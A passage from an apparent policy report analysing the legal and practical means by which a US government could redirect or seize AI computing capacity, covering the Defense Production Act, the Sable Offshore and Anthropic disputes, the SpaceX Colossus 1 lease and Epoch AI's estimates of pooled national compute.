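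Compensation also arrives late. The Army took the Omaha laundry in 1942, and in June 1949 the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to work out what the laundry's customers were worth. Computing capacity grows so quickly that a lab that waited that long could not use the money to regain its position in the AI race.

### Whether a declared war would change the answer

Courts might well give a president more room in a declared war. Congress never declared war in Korea, and many industries had stockpiles of steel, which weakened Truman's claim of an emergency. Justice Harold Burton, who voted against Truman, expressly left open what a president could do if the country faced invasion or was fighting a total war. Clark thought the president had some independent emergency power where Congress had set no procedure, and that its extent depended on how grave the danger was. A surprise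 attack that made military AI urgent would give a president a much stronger case for seizing compute than a pay dispute gave Truman for seizing the steel mills.

War does not transfer Congress's powers to the president. Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that the country was at war in fact, and still found that the Constitution leaves the supply of the armed forces to Congress. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment allows the army to house soldiers in private homes only as the law prescribes. Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which arose from a naval conflict with France. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but the president's instructions also covered ships coming from them, and the Court unanimously held that the president had exceeded his authority.

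The reply seems right about whether a president needs a law, but a declared war would probably have more effect on how judges read existing laws. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress deserves the widest latitude of interpretation, and a wartime court might accept that computing is a "necessary supply". Judges might also be slow to order a data centre's return during the fighting.

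Congress could remove the doubt with a new law. The Second War Powers Act of 1942, whose text is on govinfo, suits data centres better than any law now in force. It let the government condemn land and buildings "together with any personal property located thereon", which would cover the servers. Officials could take possession as soon as they filed the court papers. The Army used the Act to take the Omaha laundry and was inside the building a day after filing. The General Motors space took 11 days to clear, according to the opinion on Justia, although the court had granted possession on the first day. A president would still have to persuade Congress to act. Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress twice in April 1952, and it neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

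## The Defense Production Act in 2026 and its use on Sable Offshore and Anthropic

Congress let the power to requisition equipment lapse in 1953, but it kept Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president tell companies which customers to serve first. In 2026 the Trump administration used Title I to restart Sable Offshore's oil pipeline in California and threatened to use it against Anthropic. Neither case involved AI chips, but both raised the question of how broadly the Act's wording can be interpreted, and a government that wanted to redirect a data centre would rely on the same wording.

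### What Title I allows

Under 50 U.S.C. 4511(a)(1), the president can require a company to perform one contract before any other. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) states that the government regularly uses these priority orders in defence procurement, including for software and IT services. If no contract exists, the president can require any company that seems capable of the work to accept one.

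The allocation power in 4511(a)(2) is broader. The president may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under the Act's definitions, materials include components and products, services include any effort needed to produce or use an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and facilities include all types of buildings. AI chips are therefore materials, a data centre is a facility, and computing time is very probably a service. Covering services avoids the main difficulty with the older plant-seizure laws, which cover only goods.

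The government does not have to be the customer. The president can also prioritise a contract between two private parties, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Nor does there have to be a war or a declared emergency. "National defense" in the Act covers energy production, emergency preparedness and stockpiling as well as military work, as Dodge and Tucker (2026), in *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, point out. They list what a president must find before using each power:

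| Power | Section | Required finding |
|---|---|---|
| Putting one contract before others | 4511(a)(1) | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence |
| Allocating materials, services and facilities | 4511(a)(2) | The same |
| Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market | 4511(b) | The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and there is no less disruptive way to meet defence needs |
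| Using either power to maximise domestic energy supplies | 4511(c) | The materials, services or facilities are scarce, critical and essential to energy activity, and there is no reasonable alternative; orders about equipment need no such finding |

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the scarcity finding as a condition on all of Title I, but in Dodge and Tucker's list the ordinary priority and allocation powers in 4511(a) do not require it. This disagreement may not matter much for compute at present, because a president could easily find that chips are scarce.

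A company that disputed the finding might have little success in court. The Act lets the president allocate resources as he "shall deem necessary", and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that this wording gives judges no standard to apply. It cites *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that similar wording gave judges no standard for reviewing dismissals at the Central Intelligence Agency. The Office's lawyers work for the government, however, and a court might be less deferential if the order had no obvious connection to defence.

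### Refusing an order

Commerce Department regulations allow a company to reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment. The department can direct otherwise in either case.

A cloud company could not easily use the first excuse, that it does not sell the service ordered, since renting out chips is its business. Meta might be able to, because it has no cloud division. If the government ordered Meta to rent chips to another lab and Meta refused on this ground, the Commerce Department would have to decide whether to override the refusal.

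The Act provides criminal penalties for disobedience, so a company that objected would probably comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

Section 4557 gives companies unusual protection if they comply. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the government told a cloud company to cut off a lab, the company would risk prosecution by refusing, but would have a strong defence against a lawsuit from the lab if it complied. Most owners of compute would probably obey first, even if they objected to the order.

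### When the Act expires

Most of the Act now expires on December 11, 2026. Congress has extended it many times, recently for only months at a time. An extension in December 2025 moved the expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, then moved it to December 11. The bill became law on September 2, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House.

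If Congress let the Act lapse, existing priority contracts would continue. The law firm Haynes Boone points to a clause that preserves contracts and other obligations made before a lapse. The liability protection has no expiry date. If the government prioritised a compute contract on December 10, it could therefore probably hold the cloud company to it after the Act lapsed. An allocation order without an underlying contract is less certain to survive.

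A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but no one had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. The restriction would do little to protect AI companies, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. President Trump declared one over energy on the first day of his second term, and the Sable case arose from that declaration.

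### The order to restart Sable's pipeline

Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, bought an offshore oilfield and its pipelines near Santa Barbara in 2024. The onshore pipeline had been out of use since 2015, when it spilled more than 100,000 gallons of crude oil. A 2020 consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, required approval from California's fire marshal for any restart. Plains All American Pipeline owned the pipeline at the time.

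In December 2025 Sable asked the Energy Department to order it to operate, because it wanted a federal command that would override the state rules blocking its operations. The Office of Legal Counsel advised on March 3, 2026 that such an order would override them. Its lawyers accepted Sable's account of the facts without checking it.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order on March 13, telling Sable to "immediately prioritize and allocate" its pipeline services for existing and any future contracts. The Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) relied on both the national defence powers and the separate energy power. In *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026), the department justified the order by saying that California's policies had left the region and American forces dependent on foreign oil. Oil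 was flowing within days. By mid-May the field was sending about 30,000 barrels a day to California, according to the Justice Department (2026).

#### Whether "allocate" includes ordering production

Allocating something usually means sharing out what already exists, but Sable's pipeline was idle. The Office of Legal Counsel addressed this by relying on the Act's definition of "services". The president can allocate services, which the Act defines to include the effort needed to produce an industrial resource. The office concluded that the president can therefore allocate productive capacity itself and order a company to use it. It added that Congress had passed the Act partly to build up production, a purpose that would make little sense if presidents could only move existing stock around.

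There is some support for this. During the pandemic, two federal trial courts, both in cases against the meat company Tyson Foods, accepted that Title I could keep meat plants open. Dodge and Tucker also quote the Senate report on the original 1950 bill, which says the government could use these powers to, among other things, divert an industry from one type of product to another, allocate "productive facilities", or restrict less essential industries. Most of the listed uses involve steering companies that are already producing, and the list does not clearly cover ordering an idle plant to start up.

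The government would not need the strongest form of the theory to allocate compute. Nobody can store unused computing time, so allocating it can only mean deciding what working machines do next, and the words "allocate services" cover that fairly naturally. The question of compelled production would arise if the government wanted a company to finish a half-built data centre or restart one it had shut down.

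#### Whether the order overrides state law

Title I does not expressly override state law. Dodge and Tucker contrast it with Title III, which covers public investment in industry and allows the government to act "without regard to the limitations of existing law". In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, a valid order nevertheless has the force of federal law, so it displaces any state law that makes compliance impossible, and it can name the state rules that the company is to ignore. The office also treated the liability protection as an express override.

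If this view prevailed, a state could not rely on its permit rules to protect a data centre. The view might matter even more for electricity, because a government that moved chips into a new building would need a lot of spare power, and state permits can hold up generators and power lines. Experts cited in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) thought the broad reading could let the federal government override state permitting for both. States would still have their permitting role under federal laws such as the Clean Water Act.

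#### What the courts have decided

Judges have disagreed about the order. In April 2026, Donna Geck, a state judge in Santa Barbara, ruled that the order did not require her to lift an injunction on the restart (E&E News, *California judge restricts offshore oil company despite Trump administration intervention*).

On July 14, federal judge Dolly Gee dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County over permits. Sable had not shown any existing contracts that prioritised ones would displace, so it could not claim that the permit denials stopped it from complying with the Act. Gee called the argument that no such contracts were needed an apparent error of law. She did not decide whether the Act overrides state law, and Sable was free to sue again.

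On August 19, Stephen Wilson, a judge in the same federal court, took a much broader view, holding that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's operation of the pipeline. He ended the state's veto by changing the consent decree to replace the fire marshal with a federal pipeline agency (Farah, 2026, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*). He also blocked the state parks department from suing to stop the oil, according to Noozhawk, a Santa Barbara news site. But he found that Sable had broken the decree "without justification" and ordered it to pay California about $1.45 million.

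California appealed immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief was due on September 18 and the federal response on October 16. Legal experts told Goldberg that they could not recall any federal appeals court ruling on whether the Act overrides state regulation of energy projects. One of them, a former Justice Department attorney, noted that the government's reading would get no deference under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. California is challenging the order itself in a separate suit, *California v. Wright*, based on administrative law and the Constitution.

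Gee's reading would restrict the government less over compute than over oil. Opponents of the restart said that Sable had no federal contracts to prioritise. But cloud companies already have large contracts with several labs, so the government could easily identify one contract to prioritise and others to delay.

The Sable case is a weaker precedent for forcing a company to act against its will, because Sable asked for the order. Its opponents were a state, a county and environmental groups. None of these rulings settled whether Title I can compel an unwilling producer. In a dispute over compute, the lab that lost its chips would object, and the cloud company might too.

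### The threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract that barred the use of Anthropic's Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

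The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use a model. Anthropic would have kept all its compute even if it had conceded every point, so the order would have had little direct effect on its position relative to other labs. The case is still useful because it produced the most detailed public argument so far about what Title I can make an AI company do.

#### The existing model on new terms

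Hegseth might have wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that it was seeking the same product, with the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), on different terms. If so, it could rely on the allocation power, which expressly lets the president set conditions.

Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service it sold, and that it offered no customer an unrestricted Claude. It could also cite the regulation that lets a supplier reject a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, though the Commerce Department could override that. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government, which seems right for a demand that leaves the product unchanged.

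#### A retrained model

Retraining Claude to remove its safety behaviour would have been a much larger demand, because the retrained model would seem to be a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe the government can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, disagrees. He argues that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law", but that the law does not state it clearly.

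The government would have had one decent textual argument, since the Act counts the development of a critical technology item as a service. Its legal position would also have been better than the FBI's in 2015 and 2016, when the bureau tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers, and a magistrate judge in New York refused its request. A court might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

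Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. If training choices are editorial choices, an order to change them might force Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

#### The major questions doctrine

Either demand might have conflicted with the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a vast new power under an ambiguous law. The Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

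The doctrine is less of an obstacle here than it was for the tariffs, because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act so that presidents could direct industry, and priority orders are clearly an expected use of it. An objection under the doctrine gets stronger the further an order goes beyond early access to an existing product, as it would if the order rewrote a model's values or decided which AI company leads the industry.

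President Biden used the Act in Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. That makes it hard to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But Biden relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII, which is far milder than the powers in Title I.

#### What happened after the deadline

The deadline passed without an order under the Act. The administration instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its technology in government contracts. Dodge and Tucker note that Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court. Rozenshtein had already observed that calling the company a risk is hard to reconcile with the premise of a Title I order, which is that the military cannot do without the company's technology.

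None of this tested the Defense Production Act, and some lawyers think the government rarely needs to test it. Baker writes that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some cases, because companies will negotiate to avoid an order. Rozenshtein suggests that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic did not settle the dispute, which went to court. Evidently, either the threat was not credible enough or Anthropic cared too much about the restrictions to give in. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work, but they did so before the threat, so it does not explain their agreement. A threat would probably work better on a cloud company. If the government ordered it to serve one lab before another,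 the company would still be paid for its chips and would be protected from lawsuits, and it might not care much which lab wins.

### Serving one lab before another

Suppose a cloud company rents 300,000 H100e to lab B and 100,000 to lab A, and has no idle machines. Lab A is building a model for the military and wants another 200,000. The president decides that this work is necessary for the national defence and orders the company to accept lab A's contract and perform it before lab B's. Lab A now has 300,000 H100e and lab B has 100,000, but the country's total has not changed.

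The Act's text supports this order well. It lets the president put one contract ahead of "any other contract or order", which would include one the cloud company is already performing. The company already sells the service, so it has no good ground to refuse as long as lab A pays the usual price. The priority would attach to a real contract, which should satisfy even Judge Gee. Lab B would struggle to recover damages from the cloud company, and the government might not owe lab B compensation either.

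Lab B's best argument would be about the purpose of the reallocation. A military model plainly relates to defence, but if lab A were going to use most of the chips for its commercial chatbot, lab B could argue that the president was just favouring one company over another. The government would answer that the Act leaves this judgement to the president. It might win, but a sceptical judge could use the major questions doctrine to rule against it.

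The president could also use the allocation power to make the company reserve half its capacity for defence-related AI, with no particular contract in mind. The Transportation Department says it could similarly make bus companies dedicate 40% of their fleets to an emergency. The Act's wording seems to allow this, but there is little precedent. Baker found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian production.

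None of the later cases gave one company's facility to a competitor. In the California energy crisis of 2001, the government required 27 suppliers to keep delivering to a struggling utility, on terms they had already agreed to. During the pandemic, it redirected medical supplies. The Sable order goes further, but Sable kept its pipeline.

The president's power to allocate "facilities" under the Defense Production Act probably does not extend to taking the data centre from its owner and giving it to lab A. Supporters of such an order would point out that the Act defines facilities as buildings. But the government's own regulations define allocation as control over the "distribution" of materials, services or facilities, which fits deciding who may use a building better than deciding who owns it. Congress would also hardly have needed the Act's original requisition and condemnation powers if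 allocation already covered them, and a court would be reluctant to revive those lapsed powers by reading them into one word. A president who tried it would be close to Truman's position in the steel case.

A careful government lawyer would probably prefer an order that falls between these two. The president could leave the building with the cloud company and allocate all of the building's computing time to lab A for a year. The Office of Legal Counsel's view that the president can allocate "productive capacity itself" would support this, and the owner would keep its property and its rent. Lab B would still argue that the order was effectively a seizure.

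That order would affect the race between the labs nearly as much as a handover would. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so whoever controls the computing time controls what they can train. A handover would add permanence and physical control of the site. The Act's lack of a requisition power therefore protects the owners of data centres much better than it protects the labs that rent from them. The lack of that power would also complicate the merger in *AI 2027*, where the rival companies sell their compute outright, but a president who only wanted to put one lab ahead for a year might not need a sale.

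## The Colossus lease and the practical work of moving compute between companies

If a president ordered a cloud company to serve a different lab, engineers would still have to make the switch. The best evidence of how long that takes is a commercial deal from May 2026, when Elon Musk's SpaceX rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. Anthropic competes with xAI, the AI lab SpaceX had bought earlier that year. SpaceX and Anthropic both wanted the deal, so a forced transfer would probably be slower.

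### What Anthropic rented

Anthropic announced the agreement on May 6. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*, it said it would gain access to over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Epoch AI puts the site at 276,000 H100e, though its May newsletter gave a round figure of 300,000. Anthropic also took part of Colossus 2, a newer SpaceX site. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), set the price at $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June.

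Those terms are already out of date. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared SpaceX's final prospectus with the filing that Anthropic made in October for its own share sale:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic could pay in total | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
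| When either side may first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

The companies have given different reasons for the deal. Anthropic was short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in early 2026, when the company had planned for 10, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX told investors that it wanted to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX had also failed to make Colossus 1 work for its own models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Bloomberg's account is compatible with what SpaceX told investors, since chips that SpaceX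 could not use well would have been spare capacity.

### Why the handover took only weeks

Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 by June 1, less than four weeks after the announcement. This date is based on Anthropic's promise, so the true date could be somewhat later. Even so, the handover was about as quick as installing new chips. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to start earning money from new hardware in early 2025 and had cut that to "within weeks" by the end of the year. The later additions to the deal are taking longer, and Anthropic does not expect the last of the capacity until December.

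Several steps that could have delayed the transfer were easy in this case. The first was moving the previous user off the chips. A lab that gives up its chips can stop a training run and resume it from the last saved copy, but it needs other chips to do so. SpaceX had Colossus 2, where it was already training its Grok 5 model. A lab without a second site would have to abandon the run or wait for other chips, and a service with live users would need spare machines elsewhere before it could move.

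Copying the model takes much less time. Two trillion parameters stored at one byte each make a 2-terabyte file, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under three minutes. Training data can be far bigger, and ten petabytes would take more than nine days on the same link, so a lab that wanted to train at the new site would have to plan the copying in advance. Anthropic mostly wanted Colossus for answering users, which requires the model but not the training data.

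Software can be a much bigger obstacle. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each need their own low-level code, and labs spend a lot of effort tuning that code for speed. A lab may get a model running on an unfamiliar chip within days or weeks but waste much of the chip's capacity for months. Anthropic already rented all three kinds, so it was familiar with the Nvidia chips at Colossus 1. Its largest campus, in Indiana, had around 500,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. If a government gave that campus to a lab that had only used Nvidia chips, the lab would at first get much less computing power than that from it.

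Staffing and security depend more on trust. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic are for cloud services, where the owner normally keeps running the building and the customer controls its own software, so Anthropic did not have to hire people who knew the site's cooling and wiring. But it had to put its models in a competitor's building, where it could encrypt stored files and restrict access but still depended on the owner's good faith. Musk said after meeting Anthropic's people that "no one set off my evil detector", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. For a military project, the government would want vetted staff and probably separate networks, and arranging these could easily take longer than all the other steps.

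Colossus 1 also came with its power supply, which Epoch AI puts at 340 megawatts for the computing equipment. Whoever takes over a site also inherits any problems with its power. SpaceXAI said in August that it would replace 69 turbine generators that lacked permits with a 1.2-gigawatt power plant, but that this would take a year (Morales 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will remove all 69 of its unpermitted turbine power*).

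### Why training needs one large site

SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses at once. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in 卜's *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, the plan ran into delays on the links between Colossus 1 and the other two sites, which are more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment made the delays worse. SpaceX decided it was better to rent out Colossus 1 than to pay to fix these problems.

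Distance matters because the chips in a training run must stay synchronized. Each group of chips works on a different batch of data, and the groups then combine their results to update the model before starting the next batch. A run involves many thousands of these updates, and at each one the whole cluster waits for the slowest group or link.

Mixing chips causes the same kind of delay. Colossus 1 contains H100s and newer GB200s, which are about two and a half times as fast. If a run gave equal work to each chip in a group of 100 H100s and 100 GB200s, the GB200s would spend 60% of their time waiting for the H100s. The group would have a nominal capacity of 350 H100e but do the work of 200 H100s. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving the faster chips more work, but that makes the run harder to manage.

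Answering users involves much less coordination. A small group of chips can handle a conversation by itself, and the user isn't affected if the next group is older or in another state. Most experiments are also small enough to fit on one part of a site. This is why the mixed design suited Anthropic better than SpaceX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*.

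A government that collected ten medium-sized data centres would therefore have good capacity for serving users and testing ideas, but could not simply combine the sites for one enormous training run. They might still speed up training indirectly. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, and a lab with a similar split could move that work to the scattered sites and keep its best site for training.

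### How the lease affected the two labs

By Epoch AI's median estimate, Colossus 1 equaled about 23% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 and about 45% of what SpaceXAI used, so the lease took away a much larger share of the owner's compute than it added to the tenant's. The loss probably hurt SpaceX less than its size implies, because SpaceX had trouble using those chips and aimed to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e, more than twice what its lab had used before.

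The rental business appears to have since crowded out some of SpaceX's own AI work. SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, while Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). SpaceX could have kept the chips for Grok, so this is partly a choice to compete less. A lab whose compute the government took would not have that choice, and if it was only a tenant, it would not receive the rent either.

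### The price of a million H100-equivalents

Contracts rarely include a price per H100e-hour, but labs' spending gives a rough estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e. If growth was steady, capacity averaged around 900,000 H100e over the year, which gives a price of about $2 per H100e-hour. Adding the 30% rise in rents during early 2026 brings it to $2.60.

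SpaceX's June terms were dearer. They covered about 325,000 chips, some 105,000 more than Colossus 1 holds. If the extra chips were all GB200s, Anthropic was renting roughly 540,000 H100e in total, at about $3.20 an hour each. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual bill for a million H100e would be:

| Price per H100e-hour | Basis | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill | $17.5 billion |
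| $2.60 | The same, plus the 2026 rise in rents | $22.8 billion |
| $3.20 | SpaceX's June 2026 terms | $28.0 billion |

The middle figure is the best guess for a long contract, though rents may have moved again since the spring. A government that wanted a million H100e at short notice would probably pay closer to the top figure. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in November that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that this cost "significantly more" than similar compute on multi-year contracts. The company named this expense as a main reason for that quarter's operating loss.

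Buying would cost more at first than renting. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion, or about $47 billion per million H100e, so two years' rent at the middle price would nearly pay for an equivalent site. Newer chips are cheaper for the same capacity, but a government in a crisis could not wait for a new data center. Judging by OpenAI's fleet, the government would also need about 1.1 gigawatts of power for a million H100e.

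### What the owner could claim and who would lose service

SpaceX could use its contracts as evidence of the market rent the government would owe, but they would do less to support a claim for income far into the future. If in December 2026 the government took everything that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, SpaceX could count on about four more months of rent under one agreement and six under the other. Depending on how the price divides between the two, that rent would total $12 billion to $19 billion, a small part of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

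SpaceX has also weakened any claim that losing Anthropic as a customer would do it lasting harm. In June it told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the agreements ended. Government lawyers could quote this to argue that SpaceX would soon find a new tenant once it got the site back. But SpaceX attributed this to a shortage of advanced AI compute, which supports charging the government a high rent for as long as it keeps the machines.

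Anthropic's customers would feel a seizure of Colossus 1 first, because the site mainly serves people who pay for Claude subscriptions. They had usage limits before the deal and would probably face them again. Anthropic might lose a large part of its computing capacity. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue came from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is about $5.0 billion, or half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the quarter. SpaceX would supply a smaller share of Anthropic's chips, assuming that it charges more than Anthropic's other suppliers.

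If the government took all of SpaceX's data centres, it would hurt several companies, even if the president meant to weaken only one lab. Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open models, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July for newer Nvidia chips at Colossus, according to Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026). Grok would lose its main training site.

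### Electricity as a separate means of control

A government can also influence a data centre through its power supply, without touching the chips. On October 12, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an emergency order to PJM, the company that runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM had requested the order a day earlier because it expected high demand while many power stations were closed for maintenance. The order allowed PJM to make backup generators run as a last resort from October 13 to 16 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026). Combs reported in The National that PJM could direct "large-load customers" to backup power (*Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026).

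A data centre that switches to its own generators keeps computing and leaves more grid power for everyone else. The order moved no compute from one company to another. If the generators failed or ran out of fuel, the site would shut down and nobody else could use its chips. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, but much of that belongs to other users, and diesel generators are poorly suited to running a data centre for months.

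In principle a government could use the same method to favour one lab, by putting several data centres on backup power and sending the electricity they gave up to a new site full of seized chips. A lab forced onto generators could challenge this as going well beyond the October order's stated purpose of preventing blackouts. Regulators have also been reluctant to single out data centres. In the same week they rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in a shortage, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026). The order would not have applied to Colossus anyway, because Memphis is outside PJM's territory.

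### Willing and unwilling operators

The government most needs to win over the data centre's operator. A lab that rents its chips can do little to stop a transfer once its cloud company has cut off its access. It might delete its models from the machines, but that wouldn't matter to a government that only wants compute. An unwilling operator can do much more harm without openly refusing. Its engineers could follow instructions exactly and leave faults for the new users to find. Replacing those engineers would mean bringing in people who had never worked at the site.

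A cloud company that rents to many labs would often cooperate, but Google would have strong reasons to resist losing a site where it trains its own model, Gemini. SpaceX was unusually willing because it had a newer site for Grok and a tenant ready to pay a high price for the old one. A transfer without those advantages, to a lab that used different chips and needed stricter security, could plausibly take several months. Because new capacity is growing so fast, the seized chips would by then be worth noticeably less in the race.

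A president who wanted to move Colossus 1 to another lab might not need an order. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX asked for a short deal because "we might need the compute back at some point". Once the protected periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can end the lease on 90 days' notice for any reason, including a request from the White House. If it did so, the government would owe neither company compensation for a seizure.

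## Epoch AI's estimate of what pooling American compute would achieve

In July 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that a US national AI project that spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. A training run of that size would come about two years ahead of the existing trend.

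A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended such a project in November 2024. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the companies' chips would, by itself, bring progress in computing scale forward by about one year. They neither recommended the project nor predicted it would happen.

### How Berg and Ho reached their figure

Berg and Ho did the calculation in two ways, one of which started from a budget. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP and Apollo took 0.8%, which today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80% of the money spent on hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. If the project ran all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, it would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

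The other way was to extrapolate Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and expected companies to add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 this would come to 27 million H100e, which they thought could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The assumptions of the budget calculation give a lower number for the same chips:

27 million chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹

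Companies were already on course to spend about as much as an Apollo-sized project would, so the estimate includes very little new money. The gain comes from putting the chips under one organisation and using them all for one model.

The estimate for electricity is less convincing. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They appear to assume that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws only 40% of its full power, but chips in a training run draw much more than that. Without this reduction, the figure would be 18.5 gigawatts. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implies about 17 gigawatts for the same number of chips.

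Berg and Ho pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation due in 2027, which would cover their own estimate of the power needed but only about half of the higher estimates. They also suggested that the government could requisition electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer allows requisition. The shortage would mainly affect a project that put all its chips in one place, because chips that companies have already installed have power at their current sites.

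### Pooling without a giant training run

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five. Compute for frontier training had been growing about fourfold a year, so two years of progress equals a 16-fold increase. To reach 16-fold, the remaining factor of three or four has to come from using a much larger share of the chips for a single run.

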